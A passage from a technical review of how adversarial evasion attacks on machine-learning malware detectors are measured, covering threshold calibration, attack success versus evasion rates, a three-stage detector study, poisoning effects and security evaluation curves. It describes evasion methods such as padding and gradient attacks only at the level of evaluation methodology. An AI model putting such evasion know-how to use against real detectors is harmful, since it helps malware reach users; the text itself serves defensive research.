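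Across a whole test set, the error in the reported attack success rate depends on how many altered files score close to the threshold. A white-box attack on one of the hardened detectors that Li and colleagues tested succeeded 40% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. If a study calibrated such a detector to 0.5% on 1,000 harmless files, the true rate could be 1% without anyone noticing. The study would then report an attack success rate of about 27% instead of the correct 40%. This gap of about 13 percentage points is as large as many of the improvements claimed for new defences.

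Researchers can show this uncertainty by recomputing evasion at other thresholds. With 10,000 calibration files and a target of 0.5%, the threshold that would give exactly 0.5% on all harmless files lies, with about 95% confidence, between the 36th and 65th highest calibration scores. The evasion rates at those two thresholds form a band around the main result. If the attack minimizes each file's score within its budget, researchers can reuse the altered files' scores. If it stops as soon as a file's score falls below the threshold, they have to rerun it for each threshold.

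A defender who must not exceed a false-alarm limit can set a stricter threshold. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 0.5%, the threshold should be at about the 39th highest of 10,000 scores instead of the 50th. With only 1,000 files, it should be at the second highest instead of the fifth, which may lower the detection rate considerably.

### Detectors that cannot reach the chosen rate

The procedure assumes that some threshold gives the chosen false-alarm rate. This may not hold if several harmless files have the same score, because the detector must flag either all of them or none. In Berlin's test, 24 legitimate transactions shared the highest score, so the lowest false-alarm rate above zero was 0.04%. Detectors with few distinct scores have larger gaps between the rates they can achieve. If 100 decision trees each cast one vote and the score is the number of votes for "malware",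 only 101 scores are possible.

Rounding can create ties that the underlying model does not have. Many models squeeze their final output into the range from 0 to 1, and very confident results can end up at practically the same number. Berlin chose a linear model for the test because the squeezed output of a tree-based model could not separate cases at false-alarm rates below about 0.1%. Using the output from before the squeezing may help. If ties remain, a study should state the false-alarm rate the detector actually reaches. When much of the malware is tied with harmless files at the top score, raising the threshold to get a lower false-alarm rate can take the evasion rate to 100% in one step.

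Some detectors have no adjustable threshold. Certified detectors, which come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter their verdict on a file, often work by majority vote. The detector classifies many randomly altered copies of the file, or many pieces of it, and gives the most common answer. The proof depends on that answer's margin over the alternative. Requiring 70% of the votes for a malware verdict, instead of a simple majority, would change every file's margin, and the original proof might no longer apply. For this reason, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, left such models unchanged and calibrated the others to a 1% false-alarm rate.

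Researchers can still make a fair comparison by measuring the certified detector's false-alarm rate, with its range, and then setting the adjustable detectors to the same rate. This also works for commercial antivirus products that return only a verdict, if researchers run them on enough harmless files.

### Harmless files from other places and other times

A threshold calibrated on one set of harmless files can produce far more false alarms on another. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on a collection of 184,103 Windows files, but kept all harmless software built with one set of Microsoft tools out of training. At a threshold of 0.5, the network flagged 29.9% of the harmless files built with those tools and 0.09% of the other harmless files.

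A new threshold would not have solved the problem, because MalConv gave so many of the unfamiliar harmless files nearly the highest possible score that it detected no malware at a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower on those files. A tree-based model that used structural facts about each file still detected 99.2% of the malware. MalConv had apparently learned to recognise the tools used to build a program as a shortcut for judging whether it was malicious. This is an extreme case, since Canale deliberately removed a whole class of software, but a company that writes its own programs with unusual tools could have a similar problem.

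The error can also be in the opposite direction, as with the software company whose established Python packages raised far fewer false alarms than new uploads did. Calibrating the threshold on files like the ones the detector will scan addresses both errors.

A low average rate can also hide false alarms concentrated on a few users. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 harmless files with large, complex macros (small programs embedded in documents) that behaved much like malicious ones. With a threshold high enough to clear them, the detector would have called almost every file harmless. Among 100,000 ordinary files, 58 false alarms add less than 0.06 percentage points to the rate, but a firm that relies on such documents might find the detector unusable.

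Harmless software also changes over time. Canale trained another model on three months of Windows files and followed it for the next eleven. The threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The area under the ROC curve never fell below 0.9986, so anyone monitoring only that figure would have missed the problem. An evasion test run in the worst month with the old threshold would have overstated the detector's resistance, because the detector was raising six times as many false alarms as intended.

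Over several years the effect can be much stronger. *CITADEL* (2025) reports that an earlier Android detector increasingly classified harmless apps as malware on data from after 2017. It missed almost no malware in that period, but only because it flagged so many apps overall.

*ADAPT* (2025), by contrast, offers some evidence for Berlin's view that harmless files are the more stable class. On an Android dataset, two kinds of model became less confident about malware than about harmless apps, and the study concludes that change over time mainly affects malware. This does not settle whether a threshold will last. The study compares average confidence, while a 0.1% threshold depends on the highest-scoring thousandth of harmless files, whose scores can shift while the average stays the same. Many studies cannot check for such a shift. Li and colleagues, for example, had no dates for their harmless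 Windows files, so they treated them as unchanging.

Canale recommends monitoring how often a deployed detector raises an alert. When malware is rare and most alerts are false, the share of all files flagged is close to the false-alarm rate, and measuring it requires no labels. A sudden rise can also mean a real wave of malware, so someone still has to inspect a sample of the alerts. For an evasion test, the safest course is to remeasure the false-alarm rate on harmless files from the same period as the malware.

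### A detector with three stages

Commercial products usually combine several detectors. Their makers do not publish the details, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open system called OBELISK that follows the usual industrial design. A file passes through up to three stages, and the cheapest comes first:

- **Signatures.** The system compares the file with 236 patterns from known malware and with a list of 2,648 known Windows files. A match settles the verdict. This stage has no threshold, and the only way to reduce its false alarms is to delete patterns. The researchers dropped every pattern that matched a harmless training file.
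- **Static analysis.** A tree-based model estimates the probability p that the file is malware. In the standard version, one threshold separates files that the system flags at once from files that go on to the last stage. The faster versions have two thresholds, set by a number δ. The system passes a file as harmless if p is at most δ, flags it if p is at least 1 − δ, and sends it on otherwise.
- **Dynamic analysis.** A neural network reads a record of what the program does in an emulator, a simulated computer, and gives a score. One threshold then decides the verdict.

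A flagged file goes no further, so the system's false-alarm rate is the sum of three shares, each measured against all harmless files:

F = F_signatures + F_static + F_dynamic

With 10,000 harmless files, a limit of 1% allows 100 false alarms. The other figures in this example are invented. If signatures flag none of the harmless files and static analysis flags 40, dynamic analysis can flag up to 60 more. If only 500 harmless files reach it, it may flag 12% of them. A threshold that would cause far too many false alarms in a detector working alone can therefore be right for the last stage. But if static analysis flagged 120 harmless files, no threshold at the last stage could bring the total down to 1%. The last stage also can't recover malware that static analysis has already passed as harmless.

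Ponte and colleagues compared the standard system with three faster designs, each tested at twelve values of δ from 0.0001 to about 0.037, for 37 systems in total. The designs differ in how much data the static and dynamic models learn from. The researchers set each system's last threshold at the point on the test-set ROC curve closest to a 1% false-alarm rate. Because this shortcut, which Nguyen and colleagues criticise, uses the test set itself, the rate on new files could differ. Sampling error is a smaller concern. The test set began with 19,809 harmless files, so a 1% rate means about 198 false alarms, give or take roughly 14%. The researchers also left out files that failed in processing. A product in use would have to classify those files somehow, which would add either false alarms or misses.

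On unaltered files, detection improved as δ rose and fewer files reached the dynamic analysis model, the less accurate of the two. At the highest δ, even the design whose models were trained on the least data detected about 96% of the malware.

The researchers then attacked the systems with 700 malicious programs. The attacks only added content that does not affect how a program runs, either sections copied from harmless software or up to 1.5 KB of padding. There were four kinds of attacker: one with only a surrogate, one with a surrogate and the signatures, one with a copy of the static model, and one with both the static model and the signatures. For a given attacker, a program counted as evading the system if any of that attacker's altered versions of it got past every stage.

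The standard system was the most robust against almost every attacker, and it tied with other leading systems against the attacker who had only the static model. The fast design that had done so well on unaltered files was among the least robust. The faster designs were most robust at middle values of δ, about 0.003 to 0.005.

The results for each stage help explain this. In the standard system, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker could avoid the patterns. A high δ made evasion easier, because an attacker could get past the whole system by pushing p below δ. Dynamic analysis helped only when its model had been trained on all 67,611 available records. In the fast design with the highest δ, the model had been trained on 3,373 records and stopped virtually none of the attacks that reached it.

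All 37 systems had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, yet their robustness differed a good deal. In a system with several stages, many combinations of thresholds produce the same overall rate, so a study has to report the thresholds inside the system as well as the rate. Choosing δ to maximise detection of unaltered malware at a 1% false-alarm rate would have favoured the highest δ, which left the system vulnerable to attack.

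The true evasion rates could be higher than measured. Running the emulator at every step would have taken too long, so the researchers optimised their attacks against signatures and static models and then tried the altered files on the full system. An attacker who could optimise against all three stages together would do at least as well. None of the attacks changed how a program behaves when it runs, so none was designed to fool dynamic analysis.

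## What counts as a successful evasion

Researchers count the altered files that score below the frozen threshold, then decide what to divide that count by and how to treat malware that the detector missed even before it was altered. These choices can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

### Two rates that can disagree

The evasion rate is the share of all attacked malware that the detector fails to flag at the stated operating point, including malware it already missed before the attack. The attack success rate is the share of malware flagged before the attack that the detector fails to flag afterward.

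With D for the detection rate on unaltered malware and S for the attack success rate, the evasion rate E is:

E = (1 − D) + D × S

The first term is the malware that the detector missed even without alteration. The second is the malware that it flagged at first but missed once the attacker had altered it.

Here are two invented detectors with the same false-alarm rate, each tested on 1,000 malicious files:

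| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 950 | 600 |
| Missed before the attack | 50 | 400 |
| Flagged before, unflagged after | 380 | 120 |
| **Attack success rate** | **40%** | **20%** |
| All unflagged after the attack | 430 | 520 |
| **Evasion rate** | **43%** | **52%** |

B is twice as good as A by attack success rate, but more malware gets past it. Under attack, A still flags 570 files and B flags 480, so someone choosing between them should prefer A. The attack success rate is better suited to comparing several attacks on one detector, where D is the same for every attack and the two rates therefore give the same ranking.

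The attack success rate can even fall because a detector got worse at catching unmodified malware. Suppose detector A is changed so that it misses 350 of the 380 files the attack used to get past it, even when those files are unmodified. It now flags 600 files before the attack, and the attack gets 30 of them past it, so the attack success rate drops from 40% to 5% while the evasion rate stays at 43%.

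In their Android benchmark, Herzog and colleagues count an evasion as successful only if the detector flagged the malware before it was altered. Misses on unaltered malware instead lower a separate score, F1, which combines precision P with the detection rate D: F1 = 2PD / (P + D). Their monotone detectors all had an attack success rate of 0%. But one of them, a neural network called DeepDrebin+, had an F1 of only 13.1% on unaltered apps, compared with 37.5% for the same network without the monotone restriction. The monotone detector that they propose had an F1 of 38.4%, a difference from DeepDrebin+ that the attack success rate does not show.

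Studies do not name the rates they report consistently. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) and *PhantomCall* (2026) both calculate attack success only from malware that was flagged before the attack. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses "evasion rate" for the share of all altered files that get past the detector. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) uses the same name but first discards malware that the detector already missed, so its figure is an attack success rate.

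*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of successful altered files by the number of files submitted, but does not specify how it treats malware that the detector already missed. For the Strab malware family, it reports an evasion rate of 77.36% against a detector that caught 89% of the unaltered files. These figures are consistent with a test on 53 malicious files, of which the detector missed six before the attack and 41 count as evasions. If the 41 include those six, the evasion rate is 77% (41 of 53) and the attack success rate is 74% (35 of 47). If they do not, the rates are 89% (47 of 53) and 87% (41 of 47).

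### When an attack makes a missed file detectable

The formula for E assumes that altering a missed file never makes the detector flag it. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report a case where it does. They ran five automatic tools, one in two versions, on a large collection of Windows malware and kept the best altered version of each file. They tested the results on EMBER, a widely used tree-based detector.

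The larger of their two sets has 44,347 altered files. EMBER had flagged only 18,750 of the originals, and 18,441 of those evaded it after alteration, an attack success rate of 98.4%. Also counting the 25,597 files that EMBER had missed from the start as evasions gives an evasion rate of 99.3%. But EMBER missed 92.5% of the altered files, because alteration made 3,001 of the previously missed files detectable. All but one of these were altered with Pesidious, a tool that targeted a different detector.

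An attacker who could test files on EMBER would not have altered those 3,001 files, since EMBER already missed the originals. The better estimate is 99.3% for that attacker and 92.5% for one who alters every file without testing it first. A study can cover both cases by reporting how many of the files that the detector originally missed became detectable after they were altered.

The threshold adds some uncertainty to all these figures. Košťál and Jureček took it from results for an earlier EMBER model, where it gave a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and did not recheck that rate on the model they used.

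### Attacking the same files

Detectors flag different malware, so their attack success rates usually come from different files. In one set of white-box tests by Herzog and colleagues, the number of apps attacked ranged from 109 for one detector to 549 for another. The attack succeeded on every app in both sets, so the success rate was 100% for both detectors, even though one had flagged five times as many apps before the attack.

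Li and colleagues deal with this by attacking only the malware that every detector in the comparison flags. They studied AdvDA, which turns a Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. To keep up with changes in malware, it is retrained each month on older files plus 500 newly labelled ones. They trained it on one month's files and tested it on the next month's, with test months from August to December 2024. They set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

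The evaluation used two attacks. The white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes each value in the image by at most 2/255 in a weak version and 8/255 in a strong one. It is a feature-space attack because it edits only the image. The black-box attack, MalGuise, comes from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. MalGuise rewrites the program itself in ways meant to preserve its behaviour, using the detector's score to choose its changes, and the file may grow by at most 5%.

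The comparison covered nine configurations: AdvDA without a defence, six versions hardened against PGD (three training methods, each at two strengths), and two hardened against MalGuise. Weak PGD always succeeded against the undefended detector. Its success rate against the least robust PGD-hardened version averaged 40%, 27% and 18% at the three operating points.

Those three averages come from different sets of files, because the shared set grows as the thresholds fall:

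| Test month | Shared files at 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 97 | 270 | 453 |
| September | 54 | 188 | 317 |
| October | 85 | 332 | 482 |
| November | 257 | 331 | 541 |
| December | 130 | 224 | 359 |
| Total | 623 | 1,345 | 2,152 |

The files added to the set at 2% were all missed by at least one detector at 0.5%, so they are probably easier to push below a threshold. Attack success fell from 40% to 18%, but it might have fallen further on a fixed set of files.

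The smallest sets give very imprecise results. With 54 files, each file changes the attack success rate by 1.9 percentage points, and an observed rate of 40% has a 95% range of roughly 27% to 53%. With 541 files, the range is 36% to 44%. Averaging over the five months narrows the margin to about 4.5 points for the 40% average and 1.7 points for the 18% average, if the files are independent and the true rate is the same each month. The decline across operating points is therefore too large to be chance, but a gap of a few points between two defences in one month could easily be due to chance.

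An average of monthly rates also gives September's 54 files the same weight as November's 257. In one test, Herzog and colleagues instead divide all the evasions over 30 months by all the detections, because some of their detectors flag only a few apps in a month.

### For and against a shared set

The main reason to use the shared set is that all the detectors face the same files, so a difference in attack success cannot come from different denominators. The shared set also makes comparisons between two defences more precise than their separate ranges suggest, because chance affects the comparison only through the files where one defence fails and the other holds.

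The drawback is that the weakest detector limits the size of the shared set. One of the nine configurations flagged only 31.3% of the unaltered malware on average, so the set could include no more than that. Leaving this configuration out would have enlarged the set and could have changed the results for the other eight, even though those detectors would have been the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the set contains only the most confidently detected malware, and call it conservative. It is conservative about which files to include, but it probably makes attacks look less successful than they would be on everything a good detector flags.

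In the example with detectors A and B, suppose that A flags all 600 files that B flags plus 350 others, and that 250 of the 380 files that evade A after the attack are among those 350. On the shared 600 files, the attack success rate is 22% against A and 20% against B, so the two detectors look about equally robust. This comparison is fairer to A than comparing 40% with 20%, but it ignores the 350 files that only A flagged, 100 of which A still flags after the attack.

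The evasion rate also uses all the malware in the test as the denominator for every detector, so it includes the difficult files. But it mixes the effect of the attack with ordinary misses. If a report also gives the detection rate on unaltered malware, readers can separate the two by working out the attack success rate among the files each detector originally caught.

### When a defence costs detection

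The defence with the lowest attack success rate against MalGuise shows why that second figure is needed. Li and colleagues hardened one version of AdvDA by training it with MalGuise-altered copies of recent malware only, and another with altered copies of both recent and older malware. The detection rate of the version trained with both, measured on unaltered malware, was 32 to 44 percentage points lower than the undefended detector's, depending on the operating point.

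The first three columns of figures below are the study's averages. The last applies the formula for E to them.

| Detector | Training time per month | Detection of unaltered malware | MalGuise attack success | Estimated evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.24 hours | 70.3% | 12.9% | 39% |
| Recent malware altered | 0.76 hours | 70.0% | 5.1% | 34% |
| Recent and older malware altered | 18.40 hours | 31.3% | 3.2% | 70% |

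The last defence reduced attack success by a further 1.9 points, but it would miss far more malware than a detector with no defence. Li and colleagues suggest that the altered versions of old malware resembled neither ordinary files nor the newer malware, so training on them taught the detector little of use. They recommend training only on recent altered malware.

The evasion rates are rough because the attack success rates were measured on the shared set and may be higher on other files. This is unlikely to change the conclusion. The undefended detector's evasion rate would reach 70% only if MalGuise succeeded on 57% of the files the detector flags, more than four times the measured rate.

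### Robustness to one attack but not another

Hardening against one of the two attacks did not protect against the other. PGD succeeded on every file against both versions hardened against MalGuise. MalGuise succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time against the versions hardened against PGD, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. The differences between the MalGuise rates mean little because the rates varied so much from month to month, with standard deviations of about 7 to 14 percentage points.

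Protection against weak PGD (a permitted change of 2/255) did not always extend to strong PGD (8/255). The version least robust to weak PGD failed on virtually every file under strong PGD. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, strong PGD had an average success rate of 70% against the best version trained against weak PGD. Training the same method against strong PGD reduced this to 9%.

A feature-space attack need not produce a working program, so PGD's 100% success against the undefended detector does not mean that real malware could evade it so easily. MalGuise's 12.9% success rate does not make it a weak attack either. When Li and colleagues ran it against MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They think AdvDA resists it because the changes affect only small parts of the image. An attack success rate applies only to the attack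 and detector that were tested together.

### Altered files that no longer work

An altered file that no longer runs, or no longer does any harm, is useless to the attacker even if the detector misses it. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* and *PhantomCall* report a separate semantics preservation rate, the share of successful evasions that still behave like the original malware. Multiplying this rate by the attack success rate gives the share of flagged malware that the attack turned into working, undetected files. *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* (2021) uses a single measure, the share of all malware given to the attack whose altered version evades the detector and still functions.

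Suppose an attack on 100 flagged files gets 80 altered versions past the detector, but 20 of those are broken. Counting the broken files as successes gives an attack success rate of 80%. Removing them from both counts gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. Counting them as failures gives 60%, which is the most sensible figure, because an attacker with a broken file can only fall back on the original, which the detector flags.

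Košťál and Jureček did not test whether their altered files worked. They relied on tools designed to preserve a program's function, but noted that such tools sometimes produce faulty files. Their 98.4% is therefore an upper limit on the share of working evasions in their set.

They did find other invalid results. Pesidious sometimes returned the same altered file for several originals (332 cases in the larger set and 2,143 in the smaller one), and sometimes returned the original unchanged (59 and 443 cases). The researchers replaced these files with other versions. Without that check, a single altered file could have counted as many separate evasions.

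### Attacks that run out of time

Some attacks reach their time or query limit on a file before they either succeed or fail. If the attack stops working on a file as soon as it evades, the files left at the limit tend to be the difficult ones, and dropping them makes the attack look stronger. Suppose an attack attempts 1,000 flagged files and finishes 600 of them within the limit, and 540 evade. That is 90% of the finished files but 54% of the files attempted. The second figure is correct for an attacker with that limit. An attacker with a higher limit might do better, so the study also has to state the limit.

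An evaluation also needs a rule for crashes and hangs. Košťál and Jureček restarted a process once if it had written nothing to its log for ten minutes, and discarded the whole batch if it froze again. Discarding batches had little effect on their larger set, which lost at most 0.6% of its files for all reasons combined, but it could have a much greater effect for an attack that often hangs.

*PhantomCall* also reports throughput, the rate at which the attack produces successful evasions, on the grounds that an attack needing hours per file poses a different risk from one that needs minutes. Jurečková and colleagues use the average number of queries per successful evasion for a similar purpose. For the Strab family, repeated rounds of attack and retraining raised this average from 31 to 3,118. But only one file out of 53 (1.89%) evaded the retrained detector, so the new average appears to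 come from a single file. For two other families, no file evaded the retrained detector, but with about 50 files in each test, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 6%.

### Overall scores that hide losses

A detection rate that combines altered and unaltered files can greatly understate the effect of an attack. Jurečková and colleagues tested a detector on malware from the Mokes family and altered versions of the same files. Although 95.83% of the attacks had succeeded, the detection rate on this mixture was 51%, because about half the malicious files were unaltered originals and the detector caught all of them. Precision was still 100%, because the detector raised no false alarms.

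A detector's score on unaltered files can stay the same even when its ability to detect altered malware collapses. Košťál and Jureček found this when they tested the effect of poisoning by training new detectors on a mixture of ordinary files and altered malware, some of it wrongly labelled harmless. Before any poisoning, the detector for their larger set had an F1 of 0.9960 on unaltered files and missed 26.1% of the altered test files. When mislabelled malware made up just 0.5% of the training data, the F1 was still 0.9960, but the detector missed 92.8% of the altered files.

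The researchers trained 99 poisoned detectors on this set, replacing up to 20% of the training data, and F1 never fell below 0.989. It stayed stable because it was calculated on files that included no altered malware. When the researchers labelled the added malware correctly, the share of altered files that evaded detection generally fell below the original 26.1%, but F1 again hardly moved.

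## How a security evaluation curve is built

An evasion rate applies to a single perturbation budget, and there is seldom a strong reason to prefer one budget to another. Researchers therefore measure the rate at many budgets and plot the results as a security evaluation curve. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of a decade of research on attacks against machine learning, explains the curve's use with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate when nobody attacks it but loses accuracy faster as attacks grow stronger. A designer who tested both only on unaltered data would choose that one, even though it is easier to attack.

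### The procedure

For a malware detector, the procedure has six steps:

1. Train the detector and freeze the threshold that gives the chosen false-alarm rate.
2. Choose a grid of budgets, for example 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 added features. A budget of 0 means unaltered malware.
3. At each budget, attack every malicious test file, looking for the altered version with the lowest score that the budget allows.
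4. Record the share of files that score below the threshold. This is the evasion rate at that budget.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on several random divisions of the data into training and test files, with a new detector and a new threshold each time.
6. Plot the mean evasion rate against the budget, and show the spread between the divisions as error bars or a band.

Within one division, the malware and the threshold stay the same at every budget, so only the attacker's freedom changes. Some studies plot the detection rate instead, which turns the curve upside down. The spread in step 6 usually underestimates the total uncertainty, because the random divisions all draw on the same collection of files. A fresh collection could give results outside the band.

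There is another way to read the curve. Let bᵢ be the smallest budget at which file i evades the detector. With n malicious files, the evasion rate at budget ε is:

E(ε) = (number of files with bᵢ ≤ ε) / n

The curve is the cumulative distribution of bᵢ, the smallest budget each file needs to evade detection. Its height at ε = 10 is the share of malware that needs ten changes or fewer, and the budget at which it reaches 50% is the median number of changes. Files that the detector misses without any changes have bᵢ = 0, and files that cannot evade it at any budget are never counted as evading.

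### A worked example

Suppose a linear detector gives five malicious files scores of −0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 and 3.0 relative to its threshold, so it flags the last four and misses the first. The attacker may add up to four features that none of the files has yet. These features lower a score by 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The best attack adds the most effective features first.

| Budget | Total reduction in score | Evasion rate | Evasion rate with the threshold raised by 0.6 |
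|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 80% | 80% |

The file with a score of 1.0 is still 0.2 above the threshold after one added feature and evades after two. The smallest budgets at which the first four files evade are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The file with a score of 3.0 never evades, because all four features together lower its score by only 2.2.

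Now suppose the operator raises the threshold by 0.6 to reduce false alarms. Relative to the new threshold, the files score −0.8, −0.1, 0.4, 1.0 and 2.4. The last column of the table gives the new curve, which is the old one moved one step to the left. The detector's weights and the attack are the same, but the attacker now needs to change one fewer feature to reach the same detection rate.

Each curve describes a detector at one operating point, so covering two false-alarm rates requires two curves per detector.

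Researchers disagree about what an attack should aim for. Much of the research on images uses attacks that find the smallest change that produces an error. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that security tests need this, and recommend attacks that push the score as far as the budget allows. If both kinds of attack work perfectly, they give the same curve at the frozen threshold, because a file can evade within a budget exactly when the smallest change that lets it evade fits that budget.

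The attack's stopping point affects the results if the defender then lowers the threshold. With a budget of three, the second file ends up only 0.3 below the original threshold if the attack stops at its first success, but 1.4 below if it uses the whole budget.

### Where the curve starts and whether it can fall

The curve starts at the share of malware that the detector misses without any attack. In the example, this share is 20% at the first threshold and 40% at the second. A curve may be flat because the detector already misses so much malware at the start that an attack can add few more misses.

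An ideal curve can't fall as the budget grows. Any altered file that fits a budget of five changes also fits a budget of ten, so an attacker with the larger budget can always use the version that worked with the smaller one. This assumes the budget is a maximum, because an attacker who must make exactly ten changes may have to include some that raise the score.

Measured curves sometimes fall as the budget grows. A search with a larger budget may take a different path through the possible changes and end at a worse result. An attack computed against a surrogate can keep lowering the surrogate's score while the target's score starts to rise. If researchers draw a new random sample of malware for each budget, chance alone can produce a dip.

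If the attacker can see the target's scores, evaluators can correct a falling curve by carrying forward the best version found at any smaller budget. The curve then never falls, which is fair because such an attacker could do the same. An attacker who gets no feedback cannot tell which version was best, so a falling curve can be a real result, and removing the drop would exaggerate the danger.

### Early curves for spam and PDF files

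*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) turned this kind of test into a general procedure. The designer first writes down the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows and can change. The designer then works out the best attack under these assumptions, builds test data that contain it, and measures performance as the attack gets stronger. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), by members of the same group, describes this work as the first systematic treatment of the subject. Earlier studies also simulated attacks, but each used its own method, so their results were hard to compare.

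Their first example was a spam filter that looks at which words an email contains. The attacker knew every weight in the filter and could change up to a set number of words per email, either by adding words typical of legitimate mail or by disguising words typical of spam. The researchers trained eight filters on 10,000 emails, using two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 words, and tested them on the next 10,000 emails. They measured performance as the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, so each point on the security evaluation curve summarised performance across that range of false-alarm rates rather than at one fixed rate.

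Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well. Their scores all fell to zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, so every altered spam email got through at any false-alarm rate up to 10%. Between these extremes, the filters differed widely, and logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every number of changed words until all the scores reached zero. A test using only unaltered spam, or only spam with 50 changed words, would have shown no difference worth acting on.

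In another of their examples, the attacker tampered with the training data of a network intrusion detector, and the budget was the share of those data that the attacker controlled. The curves for two settings of the detector crossed, as in Biggio and Roli's hypothetical case. The setting that was slightly better without an attack became the worse one when the attacker's share reached about 1%, while the other hardly changed until the share passed 30%.

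The researchers acknowledge that such results depend on the data. They also acknowledge that their framework gives only general guidance on how to simulate an attack, which turned out to be an important limitation.

The PDF study that Biggio and colleagues first published in 2013 used the framework at a single fixed false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The detectors counted how often certain structural keywords appeared in a file, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords. The researchers randomly split 500 malicious and 500 harmless files into equal training and test sets five times. They plotted the mean share of missed malware, with error bars of half a standard deviation each way.

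Linear support vector machines missed almost all the malware after an attacker added only 5 to 10 keywords. Support vector machines with a curved boundary withstood more added keywords, and neural networks seemed much more robust than either. An attacker who had only a surrogate trained on 100 files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge.

The operating point in this study is very rough. Each test set had about 250 harmless files, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% is about one false alarm. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.01% to 2.2%. This uncertainty probably matters little for the linear detectors, which failed almost completely, but it would matter when comparing two detectors with similar results.

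### Why a measured curve is a lower bound

Much of the neural networks' apparent robustness came from a weakness in the attack. The attack calculated how small changes to the features would affect the score, then changed them in the direction that lowered it fastest. Far from the boundary between malicious and harmless, a neural network's score can be almost flat, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. For most of the malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps.

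Biggio and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that favoured changes that made a file resemble known harmless ones. This gave the search a direction even where the score was flat, and it evaded the neural networks much more often. The networks and the permitted changes were the same in both tests, so the first curve understated how vulnerable the networks were. The same modification made the attack less efficient against linear detectors, because the most direct route was already the best one.

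A successful attack on a file proves that an evasive version exists within the budget. A failed attack does not prove that none exists, since a better search might have found one. At every budget, then:

measured evasion rate ≤ worst-case evasion rate

The worst case here is the most successful possible attack on the same test files under the same rules about permitted changes. A high curve is therefore good evidence that a detector is weak, but a low curve could mean either a strong detector or a poor attack.

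According to Biggio and Roli, this misled Šrndić and Laskov, who worked on another PDF detector. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against a support vector machine with a curved boundary. They had no mathematical explanation, but suspected that the detector's complex transformation of the features was hard for an attacker to reverse. Biggio and Roli write that the attack had in effect been designed for linear detectors. Šrndić and Laskov later used the attack from the 2013 PDF study to evade PDF detectors of the type they had thought robust.

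The best white-box attack gives an upper bound on the damage that weaker attackers can do, because an attacker with full knowledge can do at least as well as one with less. Biggio and Roli write that white-box tests give "empirical upper bounds" on the damage an attack can do, but the white-box attack in a given study may not be the best one. In the PDF study, the first attack on the neural networks had full knowledge of them and still fell well short.

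The two bounds are equal when the attack is exact, as it can be for a linear detector with yes-or-no features. The measured curve is then the worst case for those test files under those rules, but it may not be the worst case for an attacker who has to edit a working program.

### Checking the attack

For other detectors, researchers need some evidence that the attack did its job. Three inexpensive checks catch many failures.

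Researchers also make the same number of permitted changes at random and plot the results as a second curve. An attack that uses knowledge of the detector should do clearly better. In the worked example, adding features at random from the four would give average evasion rates of 20%, 30%, 53%, 70% and 80% at budgets 0 to 4, compared with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 80% for the best attack. The gap is small because all four features help the attacker. A real detector may have thousands of features that do little or raise the score, so random changes should do much worse than the attack. If they do about as well, the attack's search is probably broken.

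Researchers run the search longer, or start it from several different points, and see whether the curve rises. If doubling the number of steps raises the evasion rate from 40% to 55%, the 40% was limited by computing time, not by the detector. They should continue until the curve stops rising, though even then it may be too low. In the PDF study, the first attack on the neural networks had stalled, and many more steps of the same kind would have made little difference, but a different kind of search helped. A study that runs two attacks can count a file as evading if either one succeeds, which brings the curve closer to the worst case.

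If the attacker may add and remove any feature, a large enough budget lets them make a malicious file's features identical to those of a harmless file that the detector passes. The evasion rate must then reach 100%, so a curve that levels off at 70% under these rules shows that the attacker's search is failing.

The last check needs care when the attacker may only add features, because evasion may then be impossible for some files. This is why the example curve levels off at 80% and a monotone detector's curve stays at its starting height. For a linear detector, researchers can calculate the correct ceiling by adding every permitted feature that lowers the score and counting how many files evade. Neural networks often have no such simple calculation, so a low plateau is harder to interpret.

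An attack that fails any of these checks is too weak. Passing all three doesn't establish that it is strong enough.

### The DREBIN study of 2017

DREBIN's linear detector is a good subject for a security evaluation curve because a white-box attack on its features can be exact. In a 2017 study, Demontis and colleagues compared it at a 1% false-alarm rate with detectors designed to be harder to evade.

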